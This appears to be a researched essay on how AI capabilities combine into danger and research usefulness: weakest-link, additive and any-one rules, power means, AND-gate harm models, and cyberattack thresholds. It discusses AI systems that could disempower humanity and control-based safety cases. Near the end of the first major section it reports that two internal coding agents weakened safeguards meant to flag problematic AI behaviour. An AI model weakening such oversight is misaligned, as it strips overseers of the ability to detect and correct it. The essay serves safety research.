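# Weakest-Link and Additive Models of AI Danger and Research Usefulness

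## Capability profiles and the region of useful but manageable AI

Many people who work on AI safety hope to hand part of the research to AI systems, especially research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. This hope depends on AI systems becoming good enough at research to help before they become able to cause a catastrophe that nobody can stop. The usefulness threshold is the level at which an AI system contributes substantially to research. The danger threshold is the level at which it could cause catastrophe despite the safeguards in place. Systems above the first threshold and below the second are in the useful-but-manageable region. A lot of planning in AI safety assumes that this region exists and that developers could stay in it for a while.

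It is less clear what these levels measure, because an AI system has many capabilities, which can differ a lot in strength. Suppose two systems are scored out of ten on programming, biology, long-range planning and persuasion. One gets 6 on all four, and the other gets 10, 9, 4 and 1, in the same order. Both average 6, but one may be more dangerous or a better researcher than the other.

If a catastrophe requires all four skills, the even system is more dangerous, because the uneven one would fail as soon as it had to persuade someone. If expert biology is enough by itself, the uneven system is more dangerous. If only the sum matters, they are equally dangerous. Research usefulness may follow a different rule from danger. If danger requires all four skills but research depends on one outstanding skill, the uneven system is both the better researcher and the safer of the two. If research requires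 all four skills but danger depends on one, the uneven system is both the worse researcher and the more dangerous. The region of useful but manageable AI therefore depends on how capabilities combine as well as on how high they are.

### Capability profiles and jaggedness

A capability profile is the list of an AI system's levels on separate capabilities. It can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per capability. The profiles of the imaginary systems above cover four capabilities. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) began with 18, including working memory and theory of mind (working out what other people think). They dropped two that their AI raters could not score consistently, then merged those that test questions tend to require together, which left eight.

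A high-jump analogy explains what a capability level is. An athlete with a capability of two metres clears bars up to that height and fails above it, so anyone who knows her level can predict that she will fail at three metres. Knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts predicts very little unless we also know how high the bars were. Similarly, an average score on an AI benchmark predicts very little unless we know how difficult the tasks were.

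Levels on different axes don't share a unit. A 4 for working memory and a 4 for theory of mind both mean "high for this capability", but Prunty and colleagues do not treat them as equal in any absolute sense. A profile is therefore uneven only relative to some reference. People use the human profile as that reference, and jaggedness is the unevenness of a capability profile compared with it. Helen Toner gives an example in her October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. The previous year's leading models correctly answered about half the questions on a PhD-level test designed so that a web search wouldn't settle them, but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

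The word "jagged" goes back to a 2023 field experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to AI. It improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) emphasizes how local such failures are, since a small change of phrasing or formatting can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. A profile of eight or ten capabilities averages over these differences, so it can't show them.

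Newer systems still have jagged capability profiles. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers coding agents inside the company, and EconoTimes (2026), in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, gives the main figures. On two ordinary AI research tasks from August to mid-October 2026, the agents succeeded without human help an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

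The unevenness may also follow a common pattern. Prunty and colleagues profiled six somewhat older systems from Google and OpenAI and found nearly the same profile in all of them, with strong factual knowledge and language but weak planning and reasoning about objects. This finding calls for some caution because their method had the most trouble telling the three lowest-scoring capabilities apart from the others. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) describes the systematic study of jaggedness as still "at an early stage".

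A single total hides how a model's abilities differ from one another. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored models on ten equally weighted abilities and added up the results, with 100% representing the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories. A hypothetical system that scored 5.7 out of ten on every ability would also get 57%. The total determines the profile only at 100%, which requires full marks on every ability.

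### Three rules for combining capabilities

Under the **weakest-link rule**, an outcome needs every listed capability, so the lowest one limits it, and improving the others doesn't help. In an example from Prunty and colleagues, a person with excellent spatial reasoning still can't drive without the procedural memory for working the controls. "Lowest" means lowest relative to what the task demands, so a skill that the task barely uses can be poor without being the weakest link.

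The **additive rule** sums or averages capabilities, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. For example, a candidate who does badly in geometry can still pass an exam marked on the total score by doing well in algebra. Compensation is the degree to which a strong capability can offset a weak one, and it may be only partial.

People often need some self-knowledge to compensate for a weakness. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives the example of a procrastinating student who gets a D on a midterm and doubles his effort. The student has to notice the weakness before he can work around it, and the paper lists this kind of self-monitoring among the things AI models do poorly. If that is right, then on a task where people's strengths offset their weaknesses, an AI system with the same strengths may compensate less well.

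Under the **any-one rule**, one strong enough capability produces the outcome, regardless of the others. Similarly, if someone locks herself out and four neighbours have spare keys, she needs only one of them to be at home.

It is easy to run the additive rule and the any-one rule together, because under both of them a system can get away with a weakness. They still come apart sharply. Add a third imaginary system to the first two, a specialist that is superb at biology and useless at everything else, and assume that the outcome draws equally on all four capabilities:

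| System | Programming | Biology | Planning | Persuasion | Lowest | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 6 |
| Jagged | 10 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 24 | 10 |
| Specialist | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The additive rule ranks systems by their total score, so the even and jagged systems tie and the specialist falls far behind. The any-one rule ranks them by their highest score, so the jagged system and the specialist tie and the even system comes last. Middling abilities can add a lot to the total, but they count for nothing under the any-one rule.

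This difference matters when trying to make a system less dangerous. If danger is additive, weakening any contributing capability helps a bit, but if any one capability is enough, weakening the lesser ones doesn't help while the strongest stays where it is. The difference can be easy to miss because the terms are similar. Prunty and colleagues use "compensatory" for scoring in which strengths offset weaknesses in proportion, and "ultra compensatory" for scoring that one standout strength dominates. Both terms come from a single formula with an adjustable setting.

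A rule applies to an outcome rather than to an AI system, so danger may follow one rule and research usefulness another, even for the same capability profile. Nobody can tell from the profile which rule is right, and there is little direct evidence. Prunty and colleagues had to assume a rule to infer capabilities from test results. They chose one between additive and weakest-link because it best recovered the known profiles of simulated systems, and they left the question of whether real tasks follow it to future work.

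### The sweet spot on a single scale

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a version of the useful-but-manageable region in his 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, and called it the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". In this region, the most advanced AIs are capable enough to radically improve humanity's ability to deal with the alignment problem, if people can get them to do the work. These AIs also have no way of disempowering humanity that has a non-trivial chance of success, given the countermeasures people have taken.

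*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) ranks AI systems along one rough dimension of capability. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful system it could build safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. On this scale, the sweet spot lies between the usefulness threshold and the danger threshold.

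Carlsmith sees the sweet spot, where AI is useful but still manageable, as a natural place to slow down. If the world can delay only for a limited time, a delay there gives AI time to do safety research. An earlier pause allows less of that research, and a later one means working alongside AIs that could already take over. He does not treat this argument as decisive. Early restraint might make later restraint easier, for instance by giving governments and companies practice at coordinating, and a plan to race ahead and slow down at the last moment raises doubts about whether the slowdown would work.

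There might be no range of capabilities in which AI is useful but manageable, because AIs might be able to disempower humanity by the time they can help. The range might also be so narrow that frontier AI passes through it too quickly for anyone to benefit. Or there might be enough time but no way to get good safety work out of the systems.

If capability is a single line, the first of these worries is about the order of two thresholds. When profiles are uneven, that order can differ between AI systems, because it depends on the order in which their capabilities grow. The even and jagged systems above have the same average ability, yet under some pairs of rules one of them is useful and safe while the other is neither. Developers can also push some capabilities forward and hold others back, which the single line doesn't allow for.

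Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that capability is "extremely multi-dimensional" and says that the model extends naturally, since the aim is still to avoid unsafe regions of the space. That seems right as a definition, but it doesn't specify the shape of the unsafe regions, which depends on the combination rule. In a comment on the sweet-spot essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth called the single dimension an obvious oversimplification but a reasonable one for a toy model.

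Some of the essay's own claims are hard to represent on a single line. Carlsmith suggests that AI might become useful for helping people coordinate at a lower level of capability than it becomes useful for alignment research. He also worries that the capabilities for automating AI development will arrive much earlier than those for safety work. Two AI systems with different profiles might reach these thresholds in opposite orders, but marking the thresholds as extra points on the line gives them the same order for every system.

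A single scale is tempting because it works tolerably well for people. As Prunty and colleagues point out, an employer can assume that nearly every adult applicant shares the same basic perception, reasoning and communication, and so can focus on the remaining differences. Toner criticises a well-known chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner that applies such a scale to AI. Its vertical axis labels GPT-2 a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, and the line continues up to an automated AI researcher. A label like "high schooler" describes many abilities at once only if they come in roughly human proportions.

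### What makes an AI system manageable

Whether an AI system is manageable depends on its surroundings as well as its capability profile. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make that its AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer could argue that the system is totally unable to cause one, that the control measures around it are strong enough to prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful AI, the developer could rely on the judgement of credible AI advisors.

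The argument from control measures can hold for a system that would be past the danger threshold in a less careful laboratory. The argument from trustworthiness applies to systems beyond the threshold, in what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", where AIs could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to.

People can therefore raise the danger threshold without changing the AI. Carlsmith lists work that would do so, much of which AI could help with: better computer security, tools that detect and block manipulation, and rapid diagnostics and vaccines against biological attack. Each of these counters a different capability, so the threshold rises for some capabilities and not others. How much safer this makes people again depends on how capabilities combine to create danger. A very strong defence against hacking, persuasion or biological attack could stop a catastrophe that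 needs all three, but if any one of them is enough, defenders have to cover them all.

The danger threshold can also fall. In the same comment, Wentworth distinguished between the most capable AI a company could deploy safely if it did everything right and the most capable AI it could deploy safely given how well its people actually coordinate. The danger threshold depends on how safeguards work in practice, so the second limit is the relevant one, and it is presumably lower. AI systems can also lower the threshold themselves. In October 2026, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

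## Rules for combining capabilities, from minimum to maximum

The weakest-link, additive and any-one rules are three settings of a single formula, the power mean. Its exponent, p, determines how far a strong capability can offset a weak one. For a profile of n capabilities at levels x₁ to xₙ, the power mean is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{x_1^p + x_2^p + \dots + x_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

The power mean raises each capability level to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root to return to the original scale. At p = 1, it is the arithmetic mean. Increasing p widens the ratio between high and low levels, so the highest level has more influence on the result, and the power mean approaches the maximum as p grows without limit. Negative exponents turn small levels into large numbers, so the lowest level has the most influence, and the power mean approaches the minimum as p becomes more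 negative. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0, the power mean approaches the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of all n levels.

The jagged system from the earlier example scored 10 in programming, 9 in biology, 4 in planning and 1 in persuasion. The table gives its combined score at six settings of p, then the combined score after it gains one point in either persuasion (its worst skill) or biology.

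| Rule | p | Jagged system | Persuasion up to 2 | Biology up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (weakest-link) | −∞ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 2.74 | 4.16 | 2.76 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 4.36 | 5.18 | 4.47 |
| Arithmetic mean (additive) | 1 | 6 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Quadratic mean | 2 | 7.04 | 7.09 | 7.37 |
| Maximum (any-one) | +∞ | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The even system has 6 for every capability, so it scores 6 in every row. The jagged system therefore scores lower than the even one when p is below 1 and higher when p is above 1. If research had an exponent of −1 and danger an exponent of 2, the jagged system would score 2.74 for usefulness and 7.04 for danger. Swapping the exponents would make it much more useful than dangerous.

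When p is 0 or below, a single capability at level zero makes the whole score zero, however high the other levels are. A missing capability can therefore have this effect well before the rule becomes a strict minimum. When p is above 0, the other levels still contribute to the score.

Economists worked out much of this while studying public goods, which a whole community shares. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer asked how members' separate contributions determine the amount of a public good. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, credits him with three rules, weakest link, total effort and best shot, and illustrates them with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the combined effort of its builders (total effort) or on its height at the lowest point (weakest link). If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the rule is best shot. Varian adds that many real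 systems mix these cases. Only the rules for combining contributions apply to AI capabilities, since the economic results are mostly about people leaving the work to others.

Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use a weighted power mean to put the rules between minimum and maximum on one scale. Economists classify this function by its elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Exponents below 1 give "weaker-link" goods, where small contributions matter more than large ones, and exponents above 1 give "better-shot" goods.

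Other rules besides the power mean also fall between additive and weakest-link. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to Hirshleifer's original paper, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives the smallest the most weight. With weights of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, the jagged system gets 6.5 and the even system 11.25. Under this rule, a zero on one skill doesn't make the total zero. "Somewhere between additive and weakest-link" therefore covers rules that give different results for a system with one missing skill.

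### When a total behaves like the other rules

Under the additive rule, whether one capability is enough to make a system useful or dangerous depends on the threshold for that outcome. Suppose each of n capabilities has a score between 0 and 1, all have equal weight, and the outcome occurs when their mean reaches a threshold T. A system that scores 1 on one capability and 0 on the rest has a mean of 1/n. One perfect capability is therefore enough, as under the any-one rule, only if T is at most 1/n.

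At the other end, a system that scores 0 on one capability and 1 on all the others has a mean of (n − 1)/n. If T is higher than that, a system with a zero on any capability can't reach it, so every capability is necessary, as under the weakest-link rule. The two turning points are 0.25 and 0.75 for four capabilities, and 0.1 and 0.9 for ten.

The resemblance is imperfect at both low and high thresholds. At a threshold of 0.25, four capabilities at 0.25 each also suffice, whereas under the any-one rule four middling capabilities are no better than one. At a threshold just above 0.75, the weakest of the four can be close to zero if the others are perfect. In general, each capability must be at least nT − (n − 1). With four capabilities, that minimum is 0.2 at a threshold of 0.8 and 0.6 at a threshold of 0.9.

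Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI system could get 90% on their AGI score and still be severely limited because it had no long-term memory storage. The score weights ten abilities equally, so a system missing one of them can score at most 90%. Requiring more than 90% would exclude such a system, even though the rule for combining abilities is still a simple sum.

The result also depends on whether scores are capped. If they can go above 1, one strong enough capability can lift the mean over any threshold by itself. The AGI score is capped at the level of a well-educated adult, so superhuman mathematics gets the same ten points as very good mathematics. For AI systems with some superhuman abilities, this choice of scale can determine whether a sum behaves more like the weakest-link rule or the any-one rule.

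People who study exams face a similar ambiguity. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) compares statistical models of how students solve problems that draw on several skills. One model adds the skills together and converts the total into a probability of success. In the paper's two-skill illustration, success is then likely if either skill is high. Another model multiplies a probability for each skill, so success is likely only if both are high. If we know only that one excellent skill was enough, we can't tell whether the underlying rule was a maximum or a sum with a low bar.

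Engineers choose the threshold on a sum when they decide how many components of a system must work. *Reliability* (2002), a textbook chapter on failures in engineered systems, describes a spacecraft with three identical computers that accepts any result on which at least two agree. If each computer works 90% of the time and their failures are unrelated, at least two work 97.2% of the time. Requiring all three would lower this to 72.9%, and requiring only one would raise it to 99.9%.

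### Steps that must all succeed, and alternative routes

Capabilities are rarely all-or-nothing, since an AI system may manage a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Replacing levels with probabilities of success gives a version of the weakest-link rule for steps that must all succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all of them is the product of their probabilities:

$$P(\text{all}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

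For alternative routes, where one success is enough, it is easier to work out the chance that every route fails and subtract it from one:

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

When five steps must all work and each succeeds with probability 0.8, the chance of overall success is only 0.33. If just one of five routes has to work, a 0.2 chance for each route gives a 0.67 chance overall. The two results add up to one because each route fails with probability 0.8, so the chance that all five fail is also 0.33.

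Unlike with a plain minimum or maximum, the number of steps or routes matters here. The weakest link in the five-step chain is 0.8 and would still be 0.8 with ten steps, but the probability of completing the chain would fall to 0.11. Ten routes at 0.2 would raise the chance of at least one success to 0.89.

The product also lets a strong step partly make up for a weak one. Steps with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 are as good together as two steps at 0.6, since both pairs give 0.36. But no probability can exceed 1, so a chain with one step at 0.1 succeeds at most a tenth of the time. For a fixed number of steps n, the product ranks systems in the same order as the geometric mean, which is its n-th root. Probabilistic chains therefore belong at p = 0 on the power-mean scale, while the strict minimum is the limit as p goes to −∞.

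Both formulas assume that the steps or routes succeed or fail independently. If all five instead succeed or fail together, the five-step chain works with probability 0.8, the minimum of its steps' probabilities, and the five routes give only 0.2, the maximum of theirs. *Reliability* notes that the three computers on the spacecraft offer no protection if they all run the same faulty program. Likewise, an AI system that tries five routes may fail at all of them because it lacks one skill they all require, so multiplying its failure rates would overstate its chances of success. In a chain, shared causes of success make multiplying the success rates too pessimistic.

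Most real outcomes combine the two formulas. A pathway is a route to a harmful outcome whose steps must all succeed, and there may be several pathways to the same harm. *Reliability* gives the example of a stereo with a CD player, an amplifier and two speakers, which work with probabilities of 0.97, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98. The stereo works 92% of the time if the listener needs both speakers and 96% of the time if either one is enough.

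If a stereo needs only one working speaker, there are two pathways to getting music, one through each speaker, and each works 94% of the time. If the pathways were independent, at least one would work 99.7% of the time. The true figure is 96%, because both use the same CD player and amplifier. Counting pathways without checking for shared steps can therefore make an outcome look much more likely than it is. Shared steps also help a defender, because blocking one closes every pathway that uses it.

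Researchers who infer AI capabilities from test results also use products. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) records each skill as 1 if a model has mastered it and 0 if it has not, then multiplies the values for the skills a question requires, so one missing skill makes the product zero. This rule is an assumption of the method, not a finding about language models, and the paper mentions an alternative for questions where any one skill is enough. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) chooses the rule to suit each task. It often multiplies probabilities because one capability could not make up for another in its test environments.

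### GPT-4 and GPT-5 under different exponents

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies the power mean to two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-5. It starts from the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, which is an arithmetic mean. Fourati thinks general intelligence requires adequate levels of every essential ability, and proposes averaging the power mean over all exponents from −1 (the harmonic mean) to 1 (the arithmetic mean).

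| Model | Arithmetic mean | Power mean, p = 0.5 | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

The 58 is one point above the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues now give. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 is an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so its true geometric mean is zero. Fourati avoids this result by replacing zeros with one millionth, on a scale from 0 to 1. A geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, and the tenth root of one millionth is about 0.25, so the replaced zero divides the overall score by about four instead of reducing it to zero.

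The result changes greatly with the floor. A floor of one hundredth would give GPT-5 a geometric mean of 39, and a floor of one billionth would give it 8. GPT-4's geometric mean still rounds to zero because GPT-4 has four zeros and GPT-5 has only one. The paper's text describes the geometric mean as near zero for both models, which fits the true values better than the 16 in its table.

The combined measure is less sensitive to the floor but still depends on it. GPT-5's 24 would become about 22 with exact zeros and about 36 with a floor of one hundredth. Fourati interprets the floor as the smallest competence that a test can detect, which is reasonable, but few tests of memory could distinguish one millionth of human ability from none. The general conclusion still holds, since GPT-5 scores much lower than 58 once weaknesses count for more, but the exact figure doesn't deserve much weight.

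The choice of exponent can greatly change how large an improvement appears. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in its memory-storage score, which rises from 0 to 30. The arithmetic mean would rise from 58 to 61, while the geometric mean would jump to 55. An upgrade that looks minor by the arithmetic mean would therefore look like a sudden move to generality by the geometric mean.

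Fourati supports the combined measure by pointing out that its values are close to the models' results on difficult reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 24 on the measure and 10% to 18% on one benchmark, while GPT-4 scores 7 on the measure and about 6% on another benchmark. This is weak evidence because it involves only two models, each on a different test, and there is no particular reason why a percentage of correct answers should equal a percentage of human generality.

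The result also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. Each of the ten scores is an average of scores for narrower abilities. When Fourati recalculates them with a geometric mean, GPT-5's score for processing sound falls from about 60 to near zero, because it recognised speech well but scored nothing for rhythm or musical judgement. Its score for vision falls from about 40 to near zero. If a score is an average of its parts, scoring the parts separately can lower the minimum and raise the maximum, but never the reverse. Any system will be very bad at something on a long enough list, so the weakest-link rule makes sense only for capabilities that the outcome requires.

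Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components, which fits poorly with a score that adds the components up, and they recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total. They also describe how developers use a model's strengths to work around its weaknesses. For example, a model that cannot store new memories can reread a very long record of its earlier work. They consider this inefficient and doubt that it scales to tasks lasting weeks, but it does let one ability partly compensate for another.

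Fourati uses these scores to measure how general a system is, not how dangerous it is or how useful it is for research. Generality plausibly requires breadth by definition. If a harm required only one excellent ability, the relevant figure for GPT-5 would be its highest score, which was 100.

Evidence from a larger group of models suggests that the rule affects scores far more than rankings. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 language models on long documents and combined each model's three category scores using the arithmetic mean, geometric mean, harmonic mean and minimum. A model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 would get 70 from the arithmetic mean, 54 from the harmonic mean and 30 from the minimum. The three means ranked the models in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.995. Only the minimum changed the order noticeably, moving one model by seven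 places when the documents were shorter.

This is probably because the models had similar profiles. On most of the abilities tested, a model that did better than its rivals on one also tended to do better on others, and such models rank higher under any rule. But stable rankings don't help much with thresholds, because whether a system is past the danger threshold depends on its level, and 70 and 30 could easily be on opposite sides.

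### Capabilities measured in different units

All of these formulas combine numbers from different axes, which don't share a unit. Finding a minimum requires knowing whether a system's planning is worse than its persuasion, while taking an arithmetic mean requires knowing how many points of planning are worth a point of persuasion. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes the arithmetic mean as the default for many prominent collections of AI tests, and notes that it depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

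Suppose the two systems stay the same, but the examiners start marking persuasion out of fifty while everything else stays out of ten. The jagged system's persuasion score rises from 1 to 5, and the even system's rises from 6 to 30. Their totals, which were both 24, are now 28 and 48. The jagged system's lowest score is now in planning instead of persuasion.

That mistake is easy to spot and fix by converting the marks back, but two capability scales may have no correct conversion. Prunty and colleagues set their levels roughly by how many people could meet them, so most adults can manage level 1 and only a small minority can manage level 5. But equally rare levels of memory and social understanding may not contribute equally to research, or to a catastrophe.

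The geometric mean avoids part of the problem. Marking persuasion out of fifty multiplies both systems' geometric means by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses this property to combine the energy that models consume on seven sets of tasks. In a simple sum, one coding benchmark accounted for 27% to 36% of the differences between set-ups, because it used much more energy than the others. With the geometric mean, each benchmark accounted for 9% to 20%. But the order is only sure to stay the same if the new scale multiplies every persuasion score by the same number. Adding ten points to every score, or stretching the top of the scale more than the bottom, can still change it.

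Another solution is to replace scores with ranks. The image-model benchmark in *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) does this because its tasks use incompatible measures of quality. Average ranks show which of the compared models does best, but not how many, if any, exceed a danger threshold.

Probabilities offer a common unit. A 0.8 chance of completing a biology step means the same as a 0.8 chance of completing a programming step, so it makes sense to multiply or compare them. But someone has to specify the steps and estimate the probabilities, because a general capability profile includes neither.

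Separate thresholds avoid the need to convert capabilities to a common scale. Each capability is compared only with its own threshold, and the rule counts how many thresholds the system clears. If persuasion is rescored from a 10-point scale to a 50-point scale, a threshold of 3 becomes 15, and each system stays on the same side of it. Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, developed this approach to decide who is poor when poverty includes things like health and education, which have no natural exchange rate. They set a cutoff for each kind of deprivation and a second cutoff for how many deprivations make a person poor. The method works with any scale that puts people in the right order, because stretching the scale moves people's scores and the cutoff together.

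The same method can express both extreme rules for AI. The rule is weakest-link if a harmful outcome requires a system to meet every capability threshold, and any-one if meeting a single threshold is enough. Requiring some number in between gives rules such as "any three of these five capabilities". A safety team could therefore test whether a system meets the requirements for a particular harm without deciding how to weigh biology skill against programming skill. It would still have to set each threshold correctly.

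Giving the bars different weights brings back some of the confusion. *Counting-based multidimensional poverty identification* shows that such weights are an unreliable guide to how much each item matters. Suppose three capabilities have weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the outcome requires a total weight of at least 0.5. No capability is enough by itself, but any two are. The capability with a weight of 0.10 matters as much as the other two, and equal weights with a cutoff of two thirds would produce the same rule. Listing the smallest combinations that suffice is clearer.

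Separate bars also discard information, because a system that barely misses one bar gets the same result as a system that is nowhere near it. Even a huge surplus in another capability cannot offset the miss. If strengths do compensate for weaknesses, a test with fixed bars could clear a system that is already dangerous.

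## Danger that requires every capability in a chain

Fixed capability thresholds make most sense for harms that require every step in a chain to succeed. If catastrophes are like this, jagged capabilities are good for safety, because an AI system with one serious gap is safe however strong it is in other ways.

This weakest-link argument appeals to safety teams partly because it makes their job easier. They could hardly check every way an AI system might cause a catastrophe, but they may be able to show that it can't do one thing that every catastrophe requires. Researchers have applied the argument to cyberattacks, biological weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves or deceive their developers.

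### Expected harm and the AND gate

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put numbers on the argument. They wanted a minimum standard that outsiders could apply to every AI company, because the companies' own danger thresholds differ widely. Their measure is expected harm per year, which they define separately for each pathway:

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times P \times h$$

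N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. AI could raise any of the three. The harm that AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over the pathways.

P represents the weakest-link idea. Every step must succeed, so P is the product of each step's probability of success, given that all the earlier steps succeeded. Anterola and colleagues call this an AND-gate model.

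Suppose a pathway has four steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying these gives the chain a 3.6% chance of success. The table compares this product with a strict minimum as AI improves some of the steps.

| Change | Product of the steps | Lowest step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.1 |
| Weakest step rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.072 | 0.2 |
| Third step rises from 0.5 to 1 | 0.072 | 0.1 |
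| Every step except the weakest rises to 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weakest step rises to 1 | 0.36 | 0.5 |

Doubling any step doubles the product and the expected harm, even if that step isn't the weakest. Under a strict minimum, improving the third step would do nothing. The product still resembles a weakest-link rule in one respect, because good steps have little room to improve. A step at 0.9 can't double, and perfecting all three better steps less than triples the product, while perfecting the weakest multiplies it by ten. A weak step therefore limits how much expected harm the other improvements can add, but they still add some.

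The number of attempts also matters. A step that works one time in ten won't stop an attacker who can try a thousand times. If a single success would be a catastrophe, the risk depends on the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which is 97% for a hundred independent attempts with a 3.6% chance each. Even if the weakest step worked only one time in a hundred, lowering the chance per attempt to 0.36%, the chance of at least one success would be 30%.

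Repeated attempts don't help a system that completely lacks a skill, though. The weakest-link argument is therefore much more reliable when "fails at this step" means that the system always fails than when it means that the system usually fails.

### Steps that depend on one another

The steps of a real attack are unlikely to be independent, so multiplying their overall success rates could understate the danger. If half of attackers are experts who always complete both steps of a plan, and the other half are novices who never complete either, each step has an overall success rate of 50%. Multiplying the two rates gives 25%, but 50% of the attackers succeed.

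The AND-gate model avoids this error because its probabilities are conditional. Half of the attackers complete the first step, and all of those complete the second, so the product is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. This is the chain rule of probability, which holds however strongly the steps depend on each other. A critic can't reject the model just because someone who is good at one step is probably good at the next.

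The numbers still have to be conditional, which makes them harder to obtain. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates ignore correlation between stages and don't vary with the attacker's skill. For biological attacks, they propose estimating each step separately for each level of attacker skill, so that the estimates include the advantage of a generally competent team.

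Doubling the probability of one step doubles the total probability if the other probabilities stay the same. But the later probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps, so help with an early step can change them by changing who reaches the later steps. Suppose 20 attackers in a hundred get through the first step and half of these get through the second, so ten succeed. An AI system then helps 20 more of the hundred, all novices, through the first step, but only two of them get through the second. The first probability has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4, while the second has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3 because the group attempting it is now less skilled. As a result, 12 attackers succeed, rather than the 20 who would have succeeded if the second probability had stayed at 0.5.

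Tests that show AI helping people with a single step need careful interpretation, because the same percentage improvement could double the danger or barely change it, depending on whom the AI helps and how well they can do the steps that follow.

### A threshold for cyberattacks but not for biological ones

Anterola and colleagues suggest that developers should add safeguards against cyberattacks once a model can complete a whole simulated attack. They use a practice corporate network on which Folkerts and colleagues had tested AI agents. A full attack on it takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and finished none of its ten runs. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished two of ten runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished six of ten.

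The average number of steps would have been a poor guide to this change. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps, although one finished three times as often as the other. The size of that gap is uncertain, because Mythos Preview finished only three times in ten in an earlier round of testing. An average counts every completed step, as the additive rule does, but an attacker who needs the last step gains nothing from completing only the first 20.

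This threshold is workable mainly because the test covers the whole chain, so nobody has to estimate the probability of each step or how the steps depend on one another. Anterola and colleagues multiply the step probabilities for one chain as an illustration and get about 0.08, but they took those probabilities from a ransomware scenario with different bottlenecks. They treat the result as a placeholder and use measured completion rates in their harm totals instead. The AND-gate formula explains why finishing the chain matters, but it contributes little to setting the threshold.

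Cyberattacks also leave a record, so researchers can compare their estimates with breach reports, known software flaws and surveys of victims. Outsiders can rerun the simulated attack, but the harm figures are still rough. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of expected harm a year, but they chose many of the inputs themselves, and the proposed threshold doesn't depend on this figure. Almost three quarters of the total comes from common, low-skill crime such as phishing, so the estimate mostly reflects many small harms rather than a catastrophe.

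A bigger problem is that zero successes in ten runs can't rule out a real ability, since a model that finishes 20% of the time would still fail all ten about 11% of the time. The paper lists success rates below 5% for models that never finished, which is more precise than ten or fifteen runs allow. Larger computing budgets also raised success rates, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never finishes on one budget might finish on a larger one, so the proposal fixes the budget in advance.

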